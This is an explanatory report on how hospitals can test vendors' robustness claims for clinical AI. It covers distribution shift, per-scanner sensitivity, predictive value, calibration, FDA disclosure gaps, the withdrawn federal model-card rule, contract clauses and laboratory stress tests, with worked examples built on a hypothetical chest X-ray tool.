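# How hospitals can check vendors' robustness claims for clinical AI

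## What a robustness claim says and who is responsible for checking it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission, and draft and summarise notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer develops such a tool on data from some hospitals and sells it to others, where the patients, machines and working practices differ. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or working conditions change in stated ways. Vendors usually promise robustness, and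 whether a hospital can check that promise depends on how the vendor has worded it.

A hypothetical tool flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays, and its brochure promises 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity "across all major scanners". Sensitivity is the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it leaves unflagged. No test result could contradict the brochure's claim, because it doesn't specify the scanners, the software version or a minimum performance. It is also unclear whether the 92% sensitivity holds on every scanner or only on average. A tool that finds 97% of collapsed lungs on four scanner models and 72% on a fifth averages 92% if each model contributes equally many cases.

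The word "scanner" is also vague, since it can refer to a manufacturer, a model or a single machine with its own software and settings. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on the X-rays of 115,973 women in the UK and found essentially consistent performance across machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens. Within Hologic's range, however, the AI would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model for further tests, against 6.3% on an older one. A vendor could in good faith have summarized these results as "works across all major manufacturers". Machines of the same model can also differ. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines. They found seven models,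 each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software, and one clinic whose image processing matched no other Siemens machine in the audit.

### A claim in five parts

A robustness claim is a statement that a named version of a system will meet a stated standard under stated conditions. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require an assessor to specify the object under test, the behaviour with its acceptance criterion, and the conditions before judging the evidence. Their study drew partly on a survey of 128 practitioners. Applied to the X-ray tool, these requirements give a claim with five parts. The tool, its version number and the minimums below are invented.

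| Part of the claim | In the brochure | In a form a hospital can test |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "The tool" | Version 4.2, at the factory alert threshold |
| Behaviour measured | Sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity and specificity for collapsed lungs that a CT scan confirms |
| Conditions | "All major scanners" | Adult emergency patients, standing or lying down, on six listed scanner models with listed processing software |
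| Minimum acceptable result | None | At least 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity on each model, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Evidence offered | None | Results for each model, with at least 100 confirmed collapses per model, from hospitals that supplied no training data |

The vendor needs 100 cases of collapsed lung to show that the tool meets the minimum sensitivity. If the tool finds 92 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 85% to 96%, so the lower end is just above the minimum. Where 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, gathering 100 cases takes about 5,000 consecutive X-rays, and the vendor needs that many for each scanner model.

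Real studies are often much smaller. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a commercial product and the nearest counterpart to the invented tool, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Among 940 patients, 21 had a collapsed lung that CT confirmed and that was visible on the X-ray. The software found 19 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, but the confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%, so the result would not establish the 85% minimum. The four hospitals used eight X-ray models. One hospital contributed 299 patients, all imaged on a single Siemens model, and none of them had a collapsed lung. The study therefore did not measure sensitivity on that machine, even though any list of equipment "in the study" would include it.

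How a claim describes the behaviour and the conditions can change the result more than any of this. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial product on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, as critically ill patients usually must for imaging. Overall sensitivity was 61.0%, but it was 97.4% for collapses with an air gap wider than 35 millimetres and 44.9% for smaller ones. Doctors can often manage the smaller ones without a chest tube, so a hospital might reasonably accept the product for finding large collapses and reject it for ruling out small ones, a distinction that the claim "detects collapsed lungs" doesn't make.

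### What the performance figures measure

To judge how far to trust an alert, a doctor needs the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. This share falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose 10,000 patients have an X-ray and 2% of them, 200 people, have a collapsed lung. With 92% sensitivity, the example tool flags 184 of the 200. With 90% specificity, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 others. Only 184 of its 1,164 alerts, about 16%, are correct, even though the sensitivity and specificity in the brochure are accurate.

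The share of patients with the disease can vary several-fold within one hospital. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) estimates from samples at a Munich university hospital that, among patients who had a chest X-ray, 2.5% of outpatients and 12.5% of inpatients had a collapsed lung. With unchanged sensitivity and specificity, the example tool's positive predictive value would be about 19% for the outpatients and 57% for the inpatients. Higher specificity improves this value considerably. hChestXR reached 98% specificity, and 48% of its collapsed-lung alerts were correct at a prevalence of 2.2%. Basar and colleagues caution against applying that figure to ordinary X-ray patients, because everyone in their study had also needed a CT scan.

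Most tools compute a score for each patient and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Vendors often summarise the scores with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with a collapsed lung score 0.8 and 0.4, and three without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with the collapsed lung scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Now suppose a new scanner halves every score. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5, the tool caught one of the two collapsed lungs before the change and catches neither after it.

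Something similar happened, in the opposite direction, when Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography AI on live data at two London screening services without letting it affect care. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A hospital that had asked only for the AUROC would have missed this problem, because the AUROC was 0.98, as in the earlier test on stored images. The team had set the threshold on images from 2016 and was using it in 2023. After they reset it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

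Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis and 20 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated for that group. If only 10 do, the predicted risk is twice the actual risk, and doctors who treat everyone above 15% will treat many patients unnecessarily. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists calibration, ranking ability and clinical usefulness as the main things to assess. It also explains that a developer's internal validation can miss poor calibration because it uses the same population as development, so the problem tends to appear only when the model is used elsewhere. A hospital needs the model's risk scores to check calibration. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could compute neither calibration nor AUROC.

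### The changes a hospital meets

The brochure mentions only changes in equipment, but a change in patients can matter as much, even on the same machines. In the Munich data, at the vendor's default threshold, the AI detected fluid around the lung in 76.3% of inpatients with the condition and 46.8% of outpatients with it.

Poor images are a separate problem. Nakamura and colleagues found that the software was much less likely to detect a collapse when the patient lay rotated, and that folds of skin caused 10 of its 19 false alarms. Tools that use health records have to cope with missing data instead. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends that developers aim for some loss of accuracy rather than outright failure, so a system that normally uses clinical notes and vital signs should fall back on the vital signs when the notes are missing.

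Changes in clinical practice are harder to see. For example, a sepsis model might learn that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried. If the hospital starts ordering the test for every admission, the order no longer indicates worry, although every field in the record still looks normal. *Before the Clinic* suggests training a model on older data and testing it on recent data, which at least shows whether past changes of this sort would have hurt its performance.

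Software updates can come from the scanner's maker as well as the AI's. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a mammography AI began recalling about four times as many women after an image-processing upgrade changed the images in ways hardly visible to the human eye. Resetting the AI's threshold brought the rate back to normal.

For tools built on language models, the wording of an input can change without changing its meaning. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of such models for healthcare, separates noisy or informal text from deliberate attacks and scores a model by how similar its answers are before and after the change. The weakness of this measure is that a model gets full marks for giving the same wrong answer twice.

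Adversarial robustness means robustness to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) consider such inputs to be something that model developers and testers create, not something clinics encounter. Their literature search ended in March 2023, so this view is based on studies that predate most hospital use of language models.

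Good results on one of these changes are weak evidence of good results on the others, because the changes affect different things. Blurring test images alters only the pixels, so it doesn't test how a model would handle the different mix of patients after a move from the wards to an outpatient clinic. Random noise tests how a model handles typical disturbances, but not the worst one, which an attacker would look for. Owotogbe and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. Balendran and colleagues sorted 274 publications into eight concepts of robustness, and a vendor who calls a product "robust" may mean any one of them. Several, such as robustness to errors in the training labels, concern how developers build a model more than where a hospital uses it. Research coverage is also uneven. Disturbed inputs accounted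 for 27% of the applications they counted, but they found only one study of attacks on clinical notes.

### Who checks what

The manufacturer produces the evidence because only the manufacturer controls the model and knows what went into it. For medical devices, a regulator or an appointed body reviews that evidence before the device is sold.

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which is meant for moderate-risk products. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already legally on the market. Clearance therefore allows the company to sell the X-ray tool for a stated purpose, but it does not certify 92% sensitivity on a particular hospital's scanners. The FDA generally publishes a summary of the submission,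 not the full test data. Its review also applies to the device at one point in time. Later changes generally need a new submission unless the manufacturer described them in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The version a hospital runs next year may thus differ from the version the FDA examined, which is a good reason to include the version number in the claim.

In the European Union, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess manufacturers' technical files and quality systems. A manufacturer that passes can put the CE mark on its product. The EU AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. hChestXR carried the CE mark, but the share of its lung-nodule alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 69% across the four hospitals.

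Many prediction tools inside electronic health records are not regulated as devices. In 2016 the US Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the X-ray tool remains a device. A readmission score calculated from the patient's record may fall outside the definition, provided that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. From January 2025 a different rule partly filled this gap by requiring certified record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offered, including its training data, validation and known limits. A federal rule of October 2026 withdraws that requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's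 *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule takes effect in late December 2026, with some parts following on January 1, 2027.

The hospital is responsible for checking the rest: whether the evidence covers its own scanners and patients, whether the threshold suits the prevalence of the condition on its wards, and whether staff can handle the false alerts. Groups representing healthcare providers have instead asked the FDA to hold manufacturers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That argument is persuasive for the model itself but weaker for local conditions, because a manufacturer cannot know about a scanner upgrade or a new admissions policy unless the hospital reports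 it.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who that is before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI had won an FDA contract to help work out how to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

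### When the evidence is missing

A hospital that asks for all five parts of a claim will often get two or three. It can try to make up for the missing parts with explanations, further testing, or cautious assumptions.

Explanations draw on interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. They can expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being medically relevant. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, and Rudolph and colleagues mention that X-ray models tend to mistake the drain for the collapse. A heat map that highlights the drain would give a radiologist good reason for suspicion. One that highlights the right part of the lung is reassuring about that image, but it doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong on other images.

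Further testing measures the missing number directly. The hospital or an outside laboratory only needs to run the tool on new cases and compare its outputs with trustworthy diagnoses, so the manufacturer can keep the model's internals secret. This testing takes time and many cases, as the 5,000 X-rays per scanner model suggest.

A cautious approach takes fewer resources to set up. The hospital assumes that the tool fails under any condition the vendor has not documented. It might avoid using the X-ray tool on patients who are lying down, or have a radiologist read every image whether or not the tool raises an alert. The hospital then gives up part of the benefit it paid for, and it still needs to check the safeguard. Schabacker pointed out that a hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray and still not know how often a brief glance catches a serious error.

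## What manufacturers disclose about robustness

For many American hospitals, the FDA's public summary of an AI device is the first evidence they can read that isn't marketing. The manufacturer writes the summary, which describes the device's intended use, clinical application and testing. A buyer of the X-ray tool would look there for the study that produced the brochure's 92% and 90% figures, and would hope to find results for each scanner.

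### The FDA's public summaries

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often such evidence appears. They took 1,105 summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025 and used software to search them for words such as "robustness", "repeatability", "bias" and "generalisability". Seven researchers then read the matching passages and judged whether each contained real evidence or only a passing mention. Their standard was FUTURE-AI, an international guideline with six principles for trustworthy medical AI. The guideline's lead author also worked on the review.

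The team excluded 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519. The last column below shows the results recalculated as a share of all 1,105 summaries.

| Evidence in the summary | Summaries | Share of the 519 analysed | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality (validation across several sites, datasets or devices) | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
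| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness (mostly results by patient group) | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability (data sources, version control, logs) | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The 57.6% figure excludes the 586 summaries with nothing to report, so a hospital that opens a summary at random should expect to find robustness evidence closer to 27% of the time. Of the other 519 summaries, 128 contained no evidence for any of the six principles, which brings the number with none to 714, about 65% of the total. The true share with robustness evidence could be somewhat higher than 27%, because a keyword search would miss a table headed "sensitivity by scanner". The researchers reduced this risk by also reading summaries without keyword hits.

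The type of evidence counted as robustness matters more to a hospital than the percentage. The scoring rules gave credit for stress tests, handling of missing data, resistance to noise and testing across varied images. Salih and colleagues found that the evidence was mostly about repeatability, reproducibility and test-retest reliability. These terms describe whether a device gives the same answer when the measurement is repeated, possibly by a different operator or on a second image taken minutes later. Most image-reading software passes the simplest repeatability test automatically because it always produces the same output from the same file. A repeatable tool can still be wrong, for example by missing the same collapsed lung on both of a patient's X-rays.

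The brochure's claim about scanners belongs mainly under universality, where the share falls to 33.5% of the analysed summaries and 16% of all summaries. Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers' categories include hardware compatibility, such as support for DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. A vendor could truthfully call the X-ray tool compatible with all major scanners because it opens their files, without having measured how often it misses a lung problem on images from any of them.

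The scoring was also all or nothing, so a sentence about a multi-site test earned the same mark as a full table of results. Imagine that the X-ray tool's summary describes one study of 600 stored images from four hospitals and three scanner manufacturers. Of these, 150 show a collapsed lung, and the tool found 138, which gives the 92% in the brochure. That summary would probably score for universality. But if only 10 of the 150 came from the scanner model that the hospital owns, and the tool found 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that model runs from about 60% to 98%. The hospital could calculate this only if the tool's manufacturer had published those counts.

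Disclosure has shown little visible change over five years of growing regulatory interest. Each year, between 50.3% and 67.5% of the analysed summaries included robustness evidence. Salih and colleagues tested for a trend in how many summaries covered at least three of the six principles and found an odds ratio of 1.02 per year, meaning that the odds rose by about 2% annually. The confidence interval, from 0.88 to 1.19, includes both a substantial fall and a doubling of the odds between 2021 and 2025, so the study found no improvement but did not rule one out. Fairness evidence, meaning results by patient group, rose from 12.8% of summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

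None of this proves that manufacturers skipped the tests. The reviewers had no access to the confidential submissions, which can contain far more than the public summary, and they warn against treating a missing disclosure as proof of non-compliance. The FDA may have seen results for every scanner model. But a hospital can't tell from the public summary whether an unreported test was ever run, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the vendor for the report.

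### Validation studies and recalls

Most of the studies in these summaries are retrospective, meaning the manufacturer ran the software on stored cases whose diagnosis was already known. This is a sensible way to gather enough rare cases, and if the cases come from hospitals that played no part in development, it can reveal a model that fits only its training data. However, it misses problems that arise only in live use, such as the outdated threshold in Kelly and colleagues' mammography trial.

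It is also hard to tell which patients' cases the manufacturer used. Salih and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 FDA-cleared AI devices, in which only 3.6% of the reports gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data and 81.6% gave no ages. A hospital that treats many children cannot use a sensitivity figure measured in adults. If the summary for the X-ray tool gives no ages, the hospital cannot tell whether the tool's figure was measured in adults.

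Recall records are the other public source. In the United States, a recall is usually the manufacturer's own decision to correct or withdraw a product, and for software the correction is often a patch. The FDA's database lists the affected product, the date and the stated reason, and searching it is worth an hour of a purchasing team's time. A recall for wrong measurements on images from one scanner type would be direct evidence against a robustness claim. The team could then ask the vendor which version fixed the fault and how the fix was tested.

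A clean recall record is much weaker evidence, because somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can recall the product. Suppose the X-ray tool's sensitivity is 72% on one scanner model instead of 92%, and a hospital takes 5,000 X-rays a year on that model, 2% of them showing a collapsed lung. The tool then misses 28 collapsed lungs a year instead of 8. The 20 extra misses occur about once every two and a half weeks, and the radiologist who reads each image will catch most of them, so nobody has a reason to file a complaint. If the software stopped producing any output, the hospital would call the vendor's help desk within the hour. Recalls are therefore more likely to reveal sudden, obvious failures than the gradual loss of accuracy that a change of scanner or patients tends to cause.

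The records also don't include a failure rate, because they don't include how often hospitals used the product. Defects are more likely to surface in a widely sold tool than in one running at three sites, and a manufacturer that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't.

Government agencies can also know of problems that they have not made public. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors, without announcing them, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The demands became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The case concerns insurance decisions rather than medical devices, so it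 is not evidence about FDA recalls. But it is a good reason to ask a vendor directly about past failures instead of relying on a search of public databases.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices recommends that manufacturers test on data not used in development and report performance for relevant groups of patients. It also recommends labelling that gives users the model's performance and known limits, and it includes an example of a model card, a structured summary of a model's purpose, data, validation, limits and maintenance. Such guidance, whether draft or final, creates no legal duty. A hospital can still base its questions to vendors on these recommendations, and a vendor that followed them will have the answers on file.

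### The federal model card

The US government did make a model card compulsory for one class of tools, the predictive tools in certified electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for the software's makers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data. Since January 2025, certified software has had to show 31 facts about each predictive tool, which ONC's HTI-1 rule called "source attributes". These covered the tool's training data, validation and known limits, who developed and funded it, which patients it was meant for, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The rule also required developers to apply risk management to these tools.

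The definition of a predictive tool was broad. As quoted in a comment by the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, it covered technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert or a readmission score inside the record clearly qualified. The X-ray tool would not have been covered if the hospital bought it separately and ran it in the radiology department's own system, because the duty applied to the record software and the tools it offered.

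On December 29, 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed abolishing the cards. Its main reason, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, was that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had improved patient care, for example by getting rid of untested algorithms or prompting hospitals to test a tool on local data. ONC also doubted that information about how developers had built and tested a tool would bring the expected savings and benefits.

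The proposal was part of a larger deregulation in which ONC wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. It took comments until February 27, 2026. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate requirements but disagreed with dropping the model cards, TechTarget reported. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) devoted a letter to the cards and compared them to a nutrition label. The trial lawyers' group AAJ (2026) described the requirement as one of two in the programme that were key to protecting patients from AI errors. Trial lawyers have an obvious interest in documents that show what a developer knew, but hospitals also have an interest in the cards, which gave them information they would otherwise have to negotiate for.

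The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. ONC had backed away from most of its plan. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that it removed 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, and revised seven. ONC still abolished the model cards, although a large majority of the comments had opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the cards cease to be compulsory on December 28, 2026.

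According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule is generally meant to reduce the burden on software developers and let the programme concentrate on modern data-exchange standards. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The case against the cards, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, is that clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of ONC's changes but did not mention the cards.

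The agency has a point about clinicians. A doctor responding to a sepsis alert on a night shift won't read a card with 31 entries about training data, and an unread card doesn't protect anyone. Disclosure alone also has limits. A developer could satisfy the rule by publishing a weak validation result, and nothing would improve unless a hospital read it and acted.

But Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters answered this directly by saying that the people who needed the cards sat on the committees that choose, buy and oversee such tools. A committee may open a card once before purchase and once a year afterwards, so counting how often clinicians click on it at the bedside measures the wrong thing. The lack of evidence that the cards improve care is also only weak evidence against them. A hospital that rejected a poorly tested sepsis model in 2025 because of its card had no reason to publish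 the fact, and few researchers could have designed, run and published a study of the cards within a year.

The argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility is the weakest of the three. It doesn't apply to the many record-based tools that are not devices. The discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools, and it concerns unfair treatment more than accuracy. Even where the FDA reviews a tool, about two-thirds of its public summaries contain none of the evidence that Salih and colleagues looked for, so a hospital that trusts the agency's confidential review may still have nothing to compare with its own patients.

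The old rule applies until December 28, so a US hospital can still open the attributes of every predictive tool in its record software and save a dated copy at no cost. The copy will show what the developer stated about each tool's data, validation and monitoring, which will be useful if performance later falls short. After that date, the hospital will have to ask for this information itself. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a template for a voluntary model card. A hospital could attach it to a contract so that the vendor fills in a familiar form.

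### What a hospital can obtain by contract

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is the most detailed public source of contract terms. The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. The guide's contributors came from hospitals, insurers and device makers, including Philips and Boston Scientific. If a vendor calls the terms unreasonable, a hospital can point to the device makers' involvement. The guide includes sample clauses, with the caution that they are not legal advice.

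The guide's requirements increase with the harm that a tool could cause. If the X-ray tool only marks images for a radiologist who reads every one, it fits the guide's medium category, where people review all outputs. If it decides which X-rays the radiologist reads first, it is an AI-driven triage system, which the guide classes as high impact. If it clears normal X-rays without any physician, it falls in the critical category. The hospital should decide how it will use the tool before negotiating, because the same 92% sensitivity requires much stronger evidence in the last case than in the first.

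The sample clauses are a good start, but the guide comes from a cybersecurity group, and several clauses need changes before they protect a hospital against poor robustness.

The performance clause guarantees "AI model accuracy of no less than" a percentage that the parties fill in. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that the tool gets right, which is a poor measure for a rare condition. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, the X-ray tool, at 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is right about 90% of the time, but software that never raised an alert would be right 98% of the time. The clause lets the parties specify the method of measurement, and the hospital should demand that it cover sensitivity and specificity separately for each scanner model.

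The same clause provides a financial remedy only for shortfalls in uptime, the share of time that the system is running. The suggested remedy is a 5% credit to the customer for each 0.1% shortfall. The customer gets no credit for a shortfall in accuracy. The guide's commentary also recommends penalties for missed performance baselines, but the hospital's lawyers have to write them.

Liability has a similar gap. The sample text caps what the vendor can owe and lifts the cap for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence and privacy law violations. It does not lift the cap for harm to a patient from an ordinary wrong output, although the guide's commentary warns against capping damages inappropriately in such cases. The vendor covers third-party claims over the AI's outputs if the hospital used the tool properly, and the hospital covers claims that arise from use contrary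 to the documentation. The list of scanners in the documentation can therefore affect who is liable. If the X-ray tool's documentation names six models and the hospital runs it on a seventh, the hospital may have to cover claims over a missed collapse on that machine. If the documentation refers only to "all major scanners", the two sides could dispute in court whether the seventh model was included.

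The confidentiality clause may limit a hospital's freedom to share its findings. It protects performance benchmarks, and elsewhere the guide lists test results as confidential, for a suggested five years after the contract ends. A hospital that measured 72% sensitivity on one scanner could still report a safety event to the FDA, because the guide forbids any limit on such reports. But it might not be free to tell another hospital or publish the result in a journal, so the contract needs a separate term permitting publication. The licence clause's ban on reverse engineering should also have an exception, so that the vendor cannot object when the hospital tests the tool on deliberately altered images to see where it fails.

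To keep patient data out of vendors' products, one clause in the guide bars the vendor from using the customer's data to train, improve or validate any model without written consent. The clause can also block testing that the hospital wants. If a hospital later wants the vendor to check version 4.3 on the hospital's X-rays, it will need to give written consent, which it can limit to that check and a stated set of images.

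The guide is strongest on updates. Vendors must give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes, with detailed release notes and evidence of validation, and must install each update in a test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the vendor must help it return to the previous version if performance drops. Where the FDA has approved a plan for future changes, updates under the guide should follow that plan. The right to reject an update helps little if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and switches off the old version, so the contract should state how long version 4.2 will remain available. The hospital should also notify the vendor of scanner upgrades.

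For the X-ray tool, a request built on the guide, with the missing terms added, could look like this.

| What to ask for | Terms for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Full test reports | The complete study behind the 92% and 90%: how the vendor chose the cases, who established the true diagnosis, the alert threshold, and which hospitals supplied training data |
| Results by scanner and patient group | Counts of collapsed lungs found and missed, and of false alerts, for each of the six scanner models, for patients standing and lying down, by age group and by size of collapse |
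| Version history | A dated list of every version since FDA clearance, with the changes, the retest results, any recalls, and the version that each test report describes |
| Notice of updates | 30 days' notice, a test copy, the right to refuse, and version 4.2 available for 12 months after its successor appears |
| Permission to test and publish | The right to run the tool on any images, including altered ones, alone or with an outside tester, and to publish the results after giving the vendor 30 days to comment |
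| Remedies | If sensitivity on any listed model falls below 85% in at least 100 confirmed cases, a fee reduction at once, a correction within 30 days, and otherwise the right to leave without penalty |

The remedy needs an exact trigger, or the vendor will blame any bad result on chance. The one in the table is reasonably fair to both sides. In a sample of 100 cases, a tool whose true sensitivity is 92% would score below 85% less than 1% of the time. If its true sensitivity had dropped to 80%, it would score below 85% about 87% of the time. With only 20 cases, the hospital would be much less able to tell the two apart. The trigger is deliberately looser than the standard for the vendor's evidence before the sale, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 85%. It is looser because the burden of proof shifts from the vendor to the hospital after the sale.

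Collecting 100 confirmed cases on one model could take a single hospital a year or more, so the clause should allow it to pool results with other customers that run the same version on the same model. The guide recommends contacting a vendor's existing customers before buying, and the hospital can use those calls to find partners. The guide's sample audit clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's compliance, security and data handling on 30 days' notice. It does not expressly cover the cases and diagnoses behind the performance figures, so the hospital should add them.

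A large hospital group may get most of these terms, while a small rural hospital may be offered a standard contract that the vendor has little reason to change. The guide suggests that smaller organisations focus on a baseline set of questions. For the X-ray tool, the hospital should first ask for the results by scanner. A vendor that has them can easily share a table under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor doesn't have them, the hospital learns before signing that no one has measured the claim about "all major scanners", and it can ask for a lower price, a trial period, or a contract that covers only the machines on which the vendor has tested the tool.

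## What laboratory stress tests can show

A vendor that has never tested its X-ray tool on a hospital's scanners can still test it on altered images. In a stress test, the vendor takes cases whose diagnosis is known, alters the images in a controlled way and runs the tool again. The method is inexpensive because it reuses old cases, and it can cover conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a ward. Its main weakness is that it covers only the changes that somebody thought to test.

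### How a stress test works

Suppose the vendor of the X-ray tool wants to know how well the tool works on images from portable machines. Staff wheel these machines to the bedside, and the images are often grainier. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a change that occurs in practice. Here the vendor adds grain to stored X-rays.
2. Set the severity. The vendor measures the grain in real portable images and adds the same amount, then doubles it to see where the tool starts to fail.
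3. Rerun the same cases. The version and the alert threshold stay fixed, so any difference in the answers comes from the grain.
4. Compare the result with the acceptance limit. For this tool, the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 85% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity.

Suppose the stored cases include 200 collapsed lungs. The tool finds 184 of them on the original images and 172 on the grainy ones, where it misses 15 that it had found before and finds three that it had missed. If grain made no difference, gains and losses would be about equally common, and a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the drop matters depends on the acceptance limit. The tool's 86% sensitivity on grainy images is above the limit, but the confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90% and extends below it, so the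 vendor has not shown that the tool meets the limit. A vendor that sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that the tool passes.

Severity is the easiest step to get wrong or rig, because any tool will pass if the grain is faint enough and any radiologist will fail if it is heavy enough. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* deals with this by altering health texts at several levels of severity and comparing the answers at each level with the answers for the original text. For the X-ray tool, a sensible top level is the worst image that a radiologist would still agree to read.

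### Noise, scanners and new patients

Adding grain to an image only imitates a different machine. Pathologists can test the effect more directly by scanning the same glass slide on several machines, whereas it would be unacceptable to X-ray a patient repeatedly just to test software. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a dataset with tissue from 46 organs in 91 versions, one for each combination of seven scanners and 13 staining conditions. The tissue is nearly identical in every version, so if a model's answer changes, the cause is the scanner or the stain.

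These tests have found faults that don't show up in a headline figure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which calibration varied between scanners while AUROC stayed largely the same. Model size and training scale did not reliably predict robustness, so a vendor's statement that a model was trained on millions of slides can't replace a test.

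A change of scanner can also lower a model's performance far more than that. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained models to find dividing cells in breast cancer images from four scanners. The models were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. Models trained on images from one scanner averaged 0.683 on that scanner and 0.325 on the others. A statistical measure of how much the images differed between scanners did not track these losses, so a hospital has to run the model to judge the risk and can't rely on comparing image sets.

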